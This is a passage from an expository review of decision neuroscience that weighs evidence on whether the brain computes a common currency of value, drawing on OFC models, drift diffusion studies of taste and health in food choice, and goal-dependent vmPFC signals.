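Pessiglione and Daunizeau (2021), in *Bridging across functional models*, built the supporters' interpretation into a model of the OFC. Most models of choice take the values of the options as given, but theirs computes them from the options' features. One layer of simulated neurons represents the features of an option, and a second layer combines them. A neuron outside the OFC then computes the value as a weighted sum of the second layer's activity. The features remain decodable because the first layer still represents them.

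The model also helps reconcile brain scans with recordings from single neurons. In people, total activity in the region correlates weakly with value, at about 0.05 to 0.1 in the data that Pessiglione and Daunizeau used. The network reproduced this only when it had an almost even mix of neurons that fired more as value rose (52% on average) and neurons that fired less. In an earlier set of monkey recordings, 54% of neurons fired more as value rose.

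To handle choices between two options, Pessiglione and Daunizeau added connections that let the network hold the value of the previous option while it evaluated the current one. Removing many neurons from the second layer then produced inconsistent preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, because the damaged network valued the same option differently depending on whether it came first or second. In several experiments, people with damage to the region also made such choices more often. A common currency is therefore compatible with these findings, but the model is not independent evidence for one, because the researchers designed the network to produce a value.

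Balasubramani, Moreno-Bote and Hayden (2018), in *Using a Simple Neural Network to Delineate Some Principles*, instead trained a network to choose between two gambles and then examined what it had learned. The network received the size and probability of each gamble's reward. These inputs passed through three layers of 20 units to two output units, one for each gamble, and the network chose the gamble with the higher output. After training, it picked the better gamble about 85% of the time.

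The researchers looked for units that responded equally to gambles of equal expected value, such as a 10% chance of 1.6 units of reward and an 80% chance of 0.2 units, which are both worth 0.16 on average. They found none in the three layers, and they could decode both reward size and probability from every layer. Comparison of the gambles also began before their total values were complete. Even in the first layer, units that responded positively to the value of one gamble tended to respond negatively to the value of the other, and this tendency grew stronger in later layers.

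Balasubramani and colleagues conclude that a system can choose well without neurons that encode value in a common currency. But their network has something close to a shared scale in its outputs. During training, they adjusted the output for the chosen gamble towards the reward received, so the two outputs approximate expected rewards in the same units. The network therefore shows that integration can happen as late as action selection, but not that a system can choose without any integration. It also learned only one task, and the researchers acknowledge that a network with many tasks might develop more specialised parts.

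### Does anything downstream use the total?

The two interpretations predict different responses in the cells that receive the signal. Suppose an experimenter could raise neuron 1 from 6 to 7 and lower neuron 2 from 9 to 8 while the monkey considers option B. The sum would still be 15, but the two neurons would now signal a sweetness of 2 and a probability level of 3. A downstream cell that uses only the sum should respond as before, while one that compares the options' sweetness should change its response. The monkey's choice might not change in either case, so the experimenter would have to record from the downstream cells.

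Existing evidence comes closer to meeting this test but still falls short. Zhou and colleagues cite recordings in which OFC neurons that send signals to the striatum mostly encoded integrated value, which suggests that the OFC does send out a total value. But rats can make familiar choices with the OFC switched off, so those choices cannot require a total from the OFC.

The OFC did matter when rats chose between food pellets and the value of one type had recently changed. Rats that had eaten one type before the test normally shifted their choices according to how much they preferred it, but this relationship disappeared when the OFC was switched off. Rats without a working OFC also took longer to settle on a preference between pellets they had not seen together before. Other brain areas therefore seem to need something from the OFC when a choice depends on new information. This could be an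 updated total value, or the identity of the food, which another area then uses to work out what the food is worth now.

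## How do taste and health combine when people choose food?

Brain scans and recordings show which attributes the brain represents, but different attributes may begin to affect a decision at different times. Food is useful for studying this because people can rate both its taste and its healthiness, and tasty foods are often unhealthy, so the two can favor different choices.

In a typical experiment, hungry participants rate 150 to 200 foods for taste and, separately, for health. They then choose between pairs of foods, or say whether they would eat a single food. Afterwards, the researchers pick one of these choices at random and serve the chosen food, so participants have a reason to take every choice seriously. The most informative choices are between a tastier food and a healthier one. Researchers count choosing the healthier food as successful self-control, although someone who chooses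 the tastier one may simply not mind eating unhealthily.

### A running total of evidence

Most of this research uses the drift diffusion model, a kind of evidence accumulation model with a single running total. The total starts at or near zero and moves up and down until it reaches an upper threshold, which triggers a "yes", or a lower one, which triggers a "no". Its average speed is called the drift:

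drift = w_taste × taste + w_health × health

Here w_taste and w_health are the attribute weights, and the two scores can be positive or negative. When there are two foods to choose from, the scores are the differences between their ratings. In each small step of time,

change in evidence = drift × length of the step + noise.

The noise explains why the same person sometimes answers the same question differently. Setting the thresholds further apart makes choices slower but more consistent. A starting point above zero biases the choice toward "yes" before the person has considered the food. A fixed delay accounts for the time it takes to see the food and press a key.

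In the standard drift-diffusion model, taste and health both affect the drift from the start of the decision. *Dissociable mechanisms govern when and how strongly reward attributes affect decisions* (Maier, Raja Beharelle and colleagues, 2020) uses a model in which each attribute starts to affect the drift at its own time.

Suppose a food scores +2 for taste and −2 for health, and someone gives taste a weight of 0.5 and health a weight of 0.6. With both attributes included, the drift is 0.5 × 2 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.2 per second, which favours refusing the food. But if taste enters 0.3 seconds before health, the drift is +1 per second until health enters, and the evidence climbs to +0.3 on average. It then falls by 0.2 per second, taking 1.5 seconds to return to zero. People in these experiments often answer in little more than a second, so an early "yes" becomes likely.

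With thresholds at +1 and −1, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 after one second, this person would say "yes" about 40% of the time if taste and health entered the decision together. Taste's earlier entry raises that to about 58%, although the weights are the same. Someone may therefore eat badly because they care little about health or because health enters the decision late. An analysis that estimates only weights will confuse these two causes.

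### Following a decision with a mouse

Sullivan, Hutcherson and colleagues (2015), in *Dietary self-control is related to the speed with which attributes of healthfulness*, found a way to observe these onsets. They had 28 students read a short text about the importance of healthy eating, then choose between pairs of foods by moving a cursor from the bottom of a screen to the food they wanted in one of the top corners. The foods appeared only once the cursor was moving, so the students had to decide while moving it.

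The researchers divided each movement into 101 equal slices of time and tested whether differences in taste and health predicted the cursor's direction in each slice. Across the group, taste began to have a lasting influence at slice 55 and health at slice 67. Separate estimates for each student gave a smaller gap, and Sullivan and colleagues concluded that taste began to influence the decision about 195 milliseconds before health did. For 32% of the students, health never had a reliable influence on the cursor.

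When one food was tastier and the other healthier, the students picked the healthier one 25% of the time on average, but individuals ranged from 2% to 78%. Health began to influence the choice at about slice 67 in the half of the group with more self-control and at slice 85 in the other half. The lag between when taste and health began to influence the choice accounted for 39% of the differences in self-control between students.

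That figure is probably too high, because an attribute with a large weight stands out from the noise sooner. Health could seem to enter late in some students only because it mattered little to them. Sullivan and colleagues therefore also estimated the onsets from how quickly each attribute approached its own final level of influence. By this measure, the lag accounted for 13% of the differences, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). So the experiment is better evidence for an average lag than for the lag explaining why some people have more self-control.

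*Minding One's Reach (To Eat)* (Lopez, Stillman and colleagues, 2018) describes another mouse-tracking experiment in which taste influenced choices before health did, though the gap shrank when calorie information appeared next to the foods. Health's influence may therefore be delayed partly because people have to work out how healthy a food is. Sullivan and co-author Huettel have since tested 79 hungry young adults. According to the World Economic Forum's *Taste over health* (2021), they concluded that for many people, health influences the decision too late for them to choose the healthier option.

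### Changing the weight without changing the timing

Maier and colleagues estimated when taste and health each begin to influence a choice, using choices and response times instead of mouse movements. If taste enters first, fast choices should depend on taste alone and slower choices on both attributes. A model in which both attributes enter together cannot produce this pattern, and neither can one that only starts closer to the tastier food.

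They fitted their model to 272 people from four experiments, including the 28 students. It predicted new choices slightly better than the standard version, with a mean squared error of 0.163 instead of 0.170. For the students, its estimates of when health began to influence the choice correlated moderately (0.50) with the estimates from the mouse movements.

However, health entered the decision later than taste in only 48% of the 272 people. This is probably because 174 of them came from an experiment that recruited people who wanted to maintain a healthy lifestyle, and people in that experiment tended to consider health earlier. Whether taste comes first therefore seems to depend on people's goals rather than on a fixed limit on how fast the brain can process health.

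An instruction can also change when health starts to affect the choice. In one of the four experiments, 33 people made choices in blocks of ten, each preceded by a cue to consider health, consider taste or choose naturally. The health cue increased the weight of health and made it affect the decision earlier. For some participants, only the weight or only the timing changed, which suggests that the two can vary independently.

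The best evidence for this comes from brain stimulation. Maier and colleagues passed a weak current through the scalp over the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC), in the direction that tends to reduce activity. The 57 people who received it picked the healthier food about 6 percentage points less often than they had before. The weight they gave to taste increased more than it did in people who received sham stimulation, but the timing did not change detectably. Current in the opposite direction had no clear effect on either.

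This is moderate evidence that different brain processes set weight and timing. The data were only about four times as likely if the current raised the weight of taste more than the sham did as they were if it did not. Failing to detect a change in timing is also weaker evidence than showing that the timing stayed the same. But *Older adults process the probability of winning sooner but weigh it less*, which applied a similar model to lottery choices, also supports separate processes. If earlier processing were just another sign of greater weight, older adults should have given the probability more weight.

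Maier and colleagues suggest that people might strategically time when they consider taste and health. A dieter may find it hard to stop liking ice cream, but could reject it on health grounds before thinking about its taste. Nobody has yet shown that people do this deliberately.

*Hunger shifts attention and attribute weighting in dietary choice* found that the weights also change with hunger, which increases the weight of taste relative to health. Hunger also makes people discount an attribute more heavily while they are not looking at information about it. The best-fitting model used separate discounts for taste and health.

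### Can researchers measure a person's onset time?

If late onset explains why a particular person eats badly, that person's onset should be similar from week to week. Barakchian, Raja Beharelle and Hare (2021), in *Healthy decisions in the cued-attribute food choice paradigm have high test-retest reliability*, tested 23 people five times over two weeks. How often each person chose the healthier food was very consistent, with a reliability of 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The reliability of the onset estimates was 0.58 when a cue told people to consider health, but 0.095, which is close to no consistency, when they chose naturally.

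Health affects the drift through w_health × health, and when people chose naturally, the average weight of health was close to zero. If the weight is zero, the product is zero whether health enters after a tenth of a second or a full second, so the choices and response times contain no information about the onset.

This is a problem for theories of self-control, because onsets are hardest to measure in people who give health little weight, and a late onset is supposed to explain the choices of many of these people. In the study by Sullivan and colleagues, the cursor movements of a third of the students never reliably reflected health. The analysis that gave the figure of 39% treated these students as having an onset just after the end of the trial. Without them, the figure was 29%.

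Maier and colleagues obtained more encouraging results from 37 people who returned after two weeks. The same attribute came first on both visits for 76% of them, and estimates from the first visit correctly predicted 77% of choices on the second. But the order of the weights stayed the same for 92%, and weights alone can predict many choices. For now, onset times are more useful for comparing groups or instructions than for explaining one person's diet.

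### Does self-control change the value of food?

An influential account of self-control came from an fMRI study of dieters by Hare, Camerer and Rangel (2009). As Sullivan and colleagues summarise it, vmPFC activity followed the overall value of a food in people with good or poor self-control. It responded only to taste in those with poor self-control, but to both taste and health in those with good self-control. Areas of the left dlPFC also seemed to adjust the value signal in people with good self-control. On this account, the dlPFC helps people eat well by giving health more weight in an integrated value.

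Hutcherson, Tusche and Kable (2022), in *Evidence accumulation, not 'self-control', explains dorsolateral prefrontal activation during normative choice*, argue that much of this dlPFC activity could result from the choice process itself. They simulated choices with a drift diffusion model and, as a stand-in for brain activity, summed the evidence's distance from zero up to the moment of choice. Healthy choices produced more simulated activity when the simulated person cared more about taste, even though nothing in the simulation inhibits an impulse or changes the weight on taste or health during a choice.

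One of the simulated people has a weight of 0.05 for taste and 0.02 for health. If one food is 2 points healthier than another but 3 points less tasty, the drift towards it is 0.02 × 2 − 0.05 × 3 = −0.11, and the person will rarely choose it. If it is only 1 point less tasty, the drift is −0.01 and the person is almost equally likely to choose either food. Healthy choices therefore come mostly from decisions with a drift near zero, in which the evidence takes longer to reach a threshold and more activity builds up. If we swap the weights, the drifts become +0.04 and +0.08, and the unhealthy choices come more often from the decision with the smaller drift.

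If the dlPFC increases the weight given to health, it should be especially active during healthy choices when people are trying to focus on health. If its activity instead reflects accumulation, focusing on health should make healthy choices easier and reduce the extra activity.

Hutcherson and colleagues analyzed existing scans of 113 people making food choices. When people chose naturally, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was more active for healthy choices than for unhealthy ones. When they focused on health, this difference shrank significantly and was no longer detectable. The researchers found a similar change for generous choices in 49 people who focused on ethics or on another person's feelings.

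These results make it risky to treat dlPFC activity as a measure of willpower, but they don't refute the older account. The effects were small, and one of the model's other predictions had little support. The model predicted clearly more activity for unhealthy choices when one food was both tastier and healthier, but the difference was close to zero. A region's activity could also match the model's predictions even if the region doesn't accumulate evidence itself, for example if it does something else that takes longer when choices are difficult.

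The two accounts may also apply to different parts of the dlPFC. Hutcherson and colleagues limit their conclusion to an area towards the back. In the same data, they had earlier found an area further forward that tracked attributes according to people's goals and could help change the weights. This could explain why stimulation over the left dlPFC changed the weight of taste, although stimulation through the scalp is too imprecise to show which area was responsible.

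Other evidence supports some role for regulation. In *BOLD activity during emotion reappraisal positively correlates with dietary self-control success*, Maier and Hare (2020) scanned people while they reinterpreted emotional pictures, for instance by imagining that a distressing scene came from a film. People with more activity in the prefrontal cortex and striatum when they did this successfully were also better at choosing healthy food in a separate task. The picture task involved no food choices, so accumulation during food choices can't explain the activity in it. But only 31 people had usable scans from both tasks, and activity during the food choices did not predict how well people said they regulated their emotions.

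Mouse movements suggest that people resist temptation in more than one way. If someone feels an impulse and then suppresses it, the cursor should head for the unhealthy food and turn back sharply. If taste and health compete throughout the choice, the cursor's path should bend gradually. Lopez and colleagues report that about 74% of healthy choices in one set of experiments followed a gradual path, which fits continuous competition better than a sudden act of control. The other 26% or so followed an abrupt path.

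### Separating attributes from the evidence they provide

When people make themselves care less about taste, they could be weakening the brain's representation of taste or stopping that representation from affecting the choice. The timing of brain signals can help tell these apart, but fMRI is too slow to measure that timing. HajiHosseini and Hutcherson (2021), in *Alpha oscillations and event-related potentials reflect distinct dynamics of attribute construction*, instead used EEG to record from 50 people who chose naturally, focused on healthy eating or tried to reduce their desire for all the foods. Both strategies reduced the weight of taste in people's choices.

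The researchers first used a drift diffusion model to simulate when each kind of signal should appear. Signals for taste and health should depend most strongly on people's ratings about 516 and 568 milliseconds after the food appears. The signal for accumulated evidence should depend on them most strongly about 100 milliseconds later, because evidence takes time to build up.

Each stage had a plausible match in the brain recordings. Between about 400 and 700 milliseconds, the voltage over the front and middle of the scalp varied with taste. The time course of this response fitted the simulated taste signal (correlation 0.89) better than the simulated evidence (0.77). The response did not detectably change when people tried to regulate their choices, so they still seemed to represent how tasty the food was.

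The second match was in alpha waves, rhythms of 9 to 12 cycles per second that usually weaken when a brain area is processing information. When people chose naturally, alpha waves were weaker for tastier foods from about 500 milliseconds, and this effect closely followed the time course of the simulated evidence. The effect disappeared when people regulated their choices. People whose alpha effect shrank more also tended to show a larger drop in the weight they gave taste, but the correlations were weak, at about 0.3.

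These findings suggest that people can keep representing an attribute while reducing its effect on the decision. An earlier signal may contribute to this reduction. Between 200 and 500 milliseconds, slower theta waves became stronger for tastier foods, but only when people were regulating their choices. People in whom this effect increased most also tended to reduce the weight of taste most. HajiHosseini and Hutcherson suggest that the effect reflects a process that keeps taste out of the accumulating evidence, but they found it in an exploratory analysis that needs to be replicated.

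The health results were less clear. HajiHosseini and Hutcherson found no voltage signal for health that matched the simulation. Alpha waves tracked health when people focused on it, but over partly different areas of the scalp. The researchers therefore leave open whether alpha waves reflect a single total or separate evidence for each attribute. A match with a simulated time course is indirect evidence, because other processes can rise and fall at similar times.

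### How to test whether the brain really adds

The standard model lies between the two sides of the debate over a common currency. Taste and health have separate weights and can start to influence the choice at different times, but both change the same quantity. The model fits Sripada's definition of a common currency, but it does not require the brain to compute a total value for each food.

Maier and colleagues consider staggered onsets strong support for the view that people compare separate attributes as well as overall values. But the brain could also produce staggered onsets by comparing only totals. It could value both foods by taste alone for 0.3 seconds, then add health to each total, comparing the totals throughout. As in the example of the two job candidates, both methods give the same difference, so we could not tell them apart from choices and response times.

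Researchers can more easily test whether the attributes add up at all. The model fits the data well, but Maier and colleagues compared it mainly with other models that also add taste and health. A better test would compare a food whose taste and health should cancel out with a food that scores zero on both. With weights of 0.5 for taste and 0.6 for health, a food that scores +2.4 for taste and −2 for health has a drift of zero, as does the neutral food. If taste and health enter the decision at the same time and the noise is the same, people should accept both foods equally often and equally quickly. Consistently slower responses to the tasty but unhealthy food would count against simple addition, unless people become more cautious when they notice a conflict. Sullivan and colleagues found no reliable difference in speed between choices with a conflict (1,782 milliseconds) and without one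 (1,701), but they did not match the choices on weighted value.

Adding taste and health also implies that enough taste can make up for any lack of health. If someone refuses every food below a certain level of health, however tasty, no fixed pair of weights will describe their choices. Researchers could check this by estimating the weight of health separately for delicious and bland foods. If people add the two attributes, the estimates should agree.

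Another possibility is that taste and health race to decide the choice. Each would have its own running total, and the first to reach its threshold would decide. An unhealthy food could then be rejected before the total for taste reached its threshold, but its unhealthiness could not slow that total down. So when people say "yes" to a tasty food, they should be no slower if it is unhealthy than if it is neutral for health. If the two attributes share one total, these responses should be slower when the food's unhealthiness almost cancels out its taste.

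Brain recordings could help distinguish a race from a shared total. A signal for a shared total should respond to taste and health in proportion to their current weights and reach about the same level just before each response, whichever attribute contributed more. The alpha waves that HajiHosseini and Hutcherson recorded responded inconsistently to health and did not clearly reach a fixed level. They may reflect an intermediate stage of the decision, and the final total, if there is one, may be represented elsewhere.

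## Does the brain's value signal follow reward or the current goal?

Telling people to think about health changes how much taste and health count when they choose food. This leaves open whether the vmPFC signal represents how rewarding an option is or its goal value, meaning how well it serves the person's current goal. An old newspaper is hardly rewarding, but it has a high goal value for someone who needs to light a stove.

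Most experiments cannot show whether the brain's value signal follows reward or the current goal, because researchers ask people to pick the option they like best. The most rewarding option is then also the one that best fits the goal. In memory experiments, people who had to pick which of two items they had seen more often answered faster if they had seen both many times. When asked which they had seen less often, they answered faster if both were rare. This suggests that their speed depended on how well the items fit the question rather than on frequency itself. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, reversed the question in the same way for value by asking people to pick the option they liked least.

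### Choosing the worst option

Participants rated consumer goods from 0 to 10 for how much they would like to have them, then saw the goods in sets of four. In some blocks they chose the item they liked most, and in others the item they liked least. Thirty people did this at a computer and another thirty in a scanner.

Suppose someone rates four goods 8, 5, 5 and 2. In a choose-best block they take the 8, which is 4 points above the average of the other three. In a choose-worst block they take the 2, which is 4 points below the average of the others. A signal for the chosen good's relative reward should therefore change from +4 to −4. But the 2 best meets the goal in the choose-worst block. If we score goal value there as 10 minus the rating, the chosen good scores 8 and the others average 4, so its lead is +4 in both tasks.

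Earlier studies had found that people choose faster when all the options are good, which fits the idea that the prospect of reward energises behaviour. Frömer and colleagues found the same in choose-best blocks. In choose-worst blocks the effect reversed, and people were slower when the options were better. Once the researchers accounted for the overall goal value of a set, its overall reward had no detectable effect on speed. People were not slower overall in choose-worst blocks, so a harder task does not simply explain the reversal. The reversal also appeared in a follow-up in which people received one of the products.

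An evidence accumulation model accounts for this if its input changes with the task. In the researchers' version, evidence for each option builds up separately while the options inhibit one another. The model reproduced the results of both tasks when its input was goal values, but only the choose-best results when its input was the ratings.

In the brain scans, activity across the vmPFC and ventral striatum rose with the chosen good's lead in goal value. The estimated effect of its lead in reward was close to zero, and a whole-brain search found no such effect even with a lenient threshold. This is surprising because a fixed reward signal would have been enough for both tasks. Someone who knows how much they like each good can find the lowest value as easily as the highest.

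However, activity also rose with the overall reward of the four goods, whichever task people were doing. Frömer and colleagues suggest that this reflects an automatic appraisal of the set alongside the choice. In the striatum, activity in upper parts mainly followed overall reward and activity in lower parts mainly followed relative goal value, although the researchers had not predicted this split. Goal values explained activity across the network only slightly better than reward values did, and a model with both goal values and overall reward fitted best. People also tend to feel more confident when one option's goal value is clearly higher than the others', so some of the activity could reflect confidence.

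### Fires and anchors

To choose the worst item, people still have to think about what they like. *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior* (Castegnetti, Zurita and De Martino, 2021) used goals that have little to do with liking. Its 30 participants imagined that their cargo plane had come down on a desert island. To escape, they could light a fire to attract rescuers or keep a boat anchored until morning.

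The participants first rated how useful 120 everyday items would be for each goal and estimated the items' prices. A wooden chair, for example, burns well but makes a poor anchor, while a safe makes a good anchor but burns poorly. The ratings for the two goals were barely correlated (0.12), and neither was closely related to price.

In the scanner, participants sometimes chose which of two items better served the current goal. Activity in the vmPFC was higher when the chosen item was more useful for that goal relative to the unchosen one. Activity did not detectably vary with the items' prices or their usefulness for the other goal, and neither of these predicted people's choices.

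On most trials, participants only imagined using a single item. On these trials, the fine pattern of vmPFC activity was more similar for items that were about equally useful for the current goal, although average vmPFC activity did not vary with usefulness. The goal therefore affected the vmPFC even when people had nothing to choose. Activity in visual areas rose with usefulness for either goal and with price, perhaps because anything valuable attracts attention.

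Castegnetti and colleagues then tested whether high usefulness produces the same pattern of activity in the vmPFC whatever the goal. They trained a decoder to tell more useful items from less useful ones for one goal and tested it on the other. Using vmPFC activity, the decoder was right 52.0% of the time across goals and 51.8% when trained and tested on the same goal, compared with 50% for guessing. Using dlPFC activity, it was right 54.3% of the time within the same goal but only 50.0% across goals. The researchers conclude that an item's usefulness depends on the goal, but that the vmPFC represents usefulness on the same scale whatever the goal.

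This is thin evidence for a shared code. The 52% accuracy was reliably but only slightly above chance, and the differences between regions were not statistically significant. Like Shuster and Levy's decoder for lotteries, this one cannot show a shared scale of magnitude. The result might also reflect people finding it easier to picture themselves using a useful item, whatever it is for. Participants never had to decide whether a good fuel was worth more than a good anchor, a choice that would need a shared code.

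### What this changes about the common currency

These results revise the idea of a common currency more than they refute it. A common currency requires a single scale, but that scale does not have to measure pleasure. A brain could give the wooden chair an 8 when the goal is a fire and a 2 when the goal is an anchor, and still rank every item from the wreck on one scale. That would satisfy Sripada's definition, and it could also satisfy Hayden and Niv's stricter one, which does not require an option's value to stay the same when the goal changes.

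The results count against the idea that the vmPFC stores a fixed value for each good. They also suggest a different reading of earlier experiments with auctions and purchases. People in those experiments were trying to get what they liked, so the signals for food, money and other goods could all have been goal values. These signals might overlap partly because people were doing the same task with each good. This explanation works less well for the experiment by Smith and colleagues, who found value signals while people were only looking at faces and sums of money.

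A signal for usefulness to the current goal can help someone building a fire rank fuels, but not decide whether to build a fire or secure the boat. The brain would need values for more than one goal at a time to make that decision.

### Values for a goal that does not apply

Moneta, Garvert and colleagues (2023), in *Task state representations in vmPFC mediate relevant and irrelevant value signals*, found signs that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) carries value signals for both the attribute that currently counts and the one that doesn't. Thirty-five people first learned that each of four colours and four directions of movement was worth 10, 30, 50 or 70 points. They then chose between two clouds of moving dots, after a cue told them whether colour or movement would count.

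Suppose colour counts, and the left cloud's colour is worth 50 points and the right cloud's 70. The right cloud is the correct choice, but if the left cloud's movement is worth 70 points and the right cloud's 10, movement favours the left. Participants chose correctly about 91% of the time, but they were slower when the irrelevant feature favoured the other cloud. The more points that feature would have been worth, the more it slowed them. The same happened in a second group of 21 people. Participants were evidently working out what they would have chosen under the other rule.

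Activity patterns in the vmPFC encoded the current rule, the value of the best option under that rule (the relevant value), and the value of the best option under the other rule (the irrelevant value). The relevant value was harder to decode when the irrelevant value was high. When the current rule was easier to decode, the relevant value was too, and the irrelevant value seemed to interfere less.

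If the brain had merged the two values, the vmPFC should have been more active when both features favoured the same cloud. Moneta and colleagues found no such effect, and the relevant value was no easier to decode when the two values were equal. They conclude that the vmPFC holds both values in parallel and that the values compete. The scans support this less strongly than the behaviour does. The decoder identified the correct value out of three only 35% of the time, when guessing would give 33%, and a direct test of whether one value weakened as the other strengthened narrowly missed significance (p = 0.063).

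If the brain holds two values for the same choice, one for each rule, it has a vector value. But both values were in points, and participants had also compared colours with movements during training, which encouraged them to put everything on one scale. A decoder trained only on relevant values also responded to irrelevant ones, so the two probably share part of their neural code. A brain can therefore use a common unit for different values without adding them into a single total.

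It is less clear why Castegnetti and colleagues found no sign of the other goal in the vmPFC. Part of the reason may be that they looked at average activity during choices, where Moneta and colleagues also found no effect of the irrelevant value. But Castegnetti and colleagues found no sign of the other goal in activity patterns during imagination either. People who have practised until they know what every colour is worth may recall an irrelevant value more automatically than people who have rated only once how useful a chair would be as an anchor.

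### Choosing whether to keep looking

Goals can also change during a decision, as when a shopper stops comparing phones and starts reading reviews of one of them. In *Distinct contributions of prefrontal, parietal, and cingulate signals to exploratory decisions*, Chan, Wong and colleagues (2026) scanned 24 people as they chose among options. Each option showed four possible payoffs, only one of which was real. Participants could accept an option, spend a point to reduce uncertainty by removing one of its possible payoffs, or spend a point to reveal a new option.

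Activity in the intraparietal sulcus, a groove towards the top and back of the brain, followed the value of reducing uncertainty, regardless of what people were about to do. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, followed the value of revealing a new option, though less consistently. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, which includes the vmPFC, instead followed the value of whichever action the person was about to take. Chan and colleagues see this as extending the common currency from different goods to different kinds of decision, although they doubt that it covers very complex decisions.

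The finding fits a signal for goal value, but it does not show that the brain uses a shared scale. The researchers calculated the value of accepting an option in points and the value of reducing uncertainty in points multiplied by a standard deviation, so the two values had different units. They also sorted the trials by what people went on to do, so the signal could reflect a decision already made in another region.

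### An experiment in which the vmPFC did not change

Other evidence suggests that goals act elsewhere. For *Cognitive regulation alters social and dietary choice by changing attribute representations*, Anita Tusche and Cendri Hutcherson scanned 36 people who chose foods naturally or while focusing on health or taste. Focusing on health raised the share of healthy choices from 44% to 79%. In another task, 49 people, including these 36, chose between ways of dividing money with a stranger. Focusing on the stranger's feelings raised the share of generous choices from 29% to 67%.

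Patterns in the vmPFC carried information about the separate attributes and about people's overall answers, which ranged from "strong no" to "strong yes". The instructions did not detectably change how accurately a decoder could read this information. In part of the dlPFC, however, health was easier to decode when people focused on health, and taste was harder. A decoder trained on one attribute there could not read another, so the region seems to use a separate code for each. Tusche and Hutcherson conclude that people pursue such goals by changing how the brain represents particular attributes, rather than by changing an integrated value in the vmPFC.

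The tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Tusche and Hutcherson told people to choose by preference in every condition, and participants had to eat one of the foods afterwards. Focusing on health changes how much weight people give each attribute, but they still aim to get a food they are willing to eat. Choosing the worst of four goods, by contrast, reverses what counts as a correct answer.

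The analyses also measure different things. Tusche and Hutcherson trained a separate decoder for each instruction and compared the decoders' accuracy. This method would miss the kind of reversal that Frömer and colleagues found, because both decoders would be equally accurate if vmPFC activity rose with liking in one condition and fell with it in another. A decoder trained on choose-best trials and tested on choose-worst trials would reveal such a reversal, because it would predict higher liking for the options people liked less.

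A further problem is that people's overall answers already take the instruction into account. If someone focusing on health gives broccoli a "strong yes", broccoli has a high goal value for them at that moment. So if the vmPFC signals goal value, its activity should predict the answers equally well under every instruction, and it did.

The results for single attributes are harder to reconcile with a signal for goal value. Focusing on health cut the weight of taste in people's choices by almost three-quarters, so a signal for an option's total value should have carried less information about taste. Tusche and Hutcherson found no such drop, even in follow-up tests of the vmPFC. They may have lacked the statistical power to detect a change, especially for health, which they could decode from only a tiny part of the region. But the experiments that did find effects of goals scanned even fewer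 people, so sample size alone cannot explain the disagreement.

Other brain-imaging studies have mixed results. Vaidya and Fellows cite experiments in which telling people to focus on taste or health changed which attributes vmPFC activity followed. Tusche and Hutcherson cite others in which people regulated their choices without any change in the region's average activity. Overall, the vmPFC signal seems to change most clearly when a new goal changes which answer is right, and less reliably when people try to weigh familiar attributes differently.

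### Value as progress towards a goal

If value depends on goals, a theory of value has to explain where goals come from and how they give things value. In *Where does value come from?* (2019), Juechems and Summerfield start from a gap in reinforcement learning. In a video game, a programmer decides what earns points, but nothing in nature awards points for eating an apple. The apple's taste is only a sensation, and the brain has to work out what that sensation is worth.

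Their answer builds on older theories of hunger and thirst. The brain represents its current internal state and a desired state, or setpoint, on several dimensions. The value of an outcome is how much closer it brings the current state to the desired one:

distance = (Σ |desiredᵢ − currentᵢ|ᵏ)^(1/k)

value = distance before − distance after

The number k sets how strongly the largest shortfall dominates. Suppose an animal is 4 units short of water and 3 units short of food. The table shows the value of one unit of each.

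| k | One unit of water | One unit of food |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Very large | 1 | 0 |

When k is 1, the animal is indifferent. When k is 2, it prefers water because it needs water more, though a second unit of water is worth only 0.64. When k is very large, only the greatest need counts.

Juechems and Summerfield extend this idea from bodily needs to goals such as financial security, health and professional status. They point to taxi drivers, who tend to go home once they have earned a certain amount, even on busy days. However, animals keep eating after researchers put food directly into their stomachs, and they will drink sweetened water with no nutritional value. Juechems and Summerfield accept that people and animals do some things purely for pleasure, so progress towards goals cannot be the only source of value.

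Brain scans provide some evidence for the theory. In *A Network for Computing Value Equilibrium in the Human Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues asked people to collect lions and elephants for a virtual zoo. The pay depended on whichever animal they had fewer of, so 2 lions and 6 elephants earned only 2 units. Activity in the vmPFC followed how much a choice evened out the numbers, regardless of the total number of animals. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex followed the size of the imbalance. But both animals earned money, and the payment rule determined how participants should weigh one against the other.

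Such a rule rarely exists outside the laboratory. Juechems and Summerfield present their theory as an alternative to a common currency. In their theory, needs stay on separate dimensions and the greatest need determines the choice. But the distance in their formula is a single number, so the formula itself reduces those dimensions to one scale. Even deciding which need is greatest requires a shared unit. Suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water, so thirst is the greater need. If we measured food in units half the size, the animal would be 6 units short of food, and hunger would become the greater need. Evolution may have fixed the units for hunger and thirst, but it is hard to see what fixes them for goals such as becoming a lawyer and being a good parent.

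The theory also doesn't fully explain why people adopt such goals. In reinforcement learning, an agent pursues a goal because of the reward it will bring. If reward is itself progress towards a goal, that explanation is circular. Someone torn between two careers, for example, could know exactly how far they are from each and still not know which to pursue. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that some goals arise as means to simpler ones and that others come from friends or advertising, but they admit they do not know how people arrive at their goals.

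## Could apparent value signals be products of how experiments are designed?

A signal that follows people's goals can look like a reward signal, and many other things also vary with value. A monkey that sees its favourite juice may pay closer attention, become more aroused and prepare a quicker movement, and neurons that respond to any of these will seem to respond to value. In *The problem with value*, O'Doherty (2014) adds that an apparent value signal might instead represent which reward is coming or the information that a picture provides.

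### Telling value from what accompanies it

Punishments help researchers separate value from salience, because a mild shock should lower a value signal but raise a salience signal. *Disentangling neural representations of value and salience in the human brain* (2014) reports that activity patterns in the orbitofrontal cortex followed value and were similar for pleasant and unpleasant outcomes. This is better evidence of a value signal than decoding from rewards alone, although similar patterns do not prove that gains and losses share one scale of magnitude.

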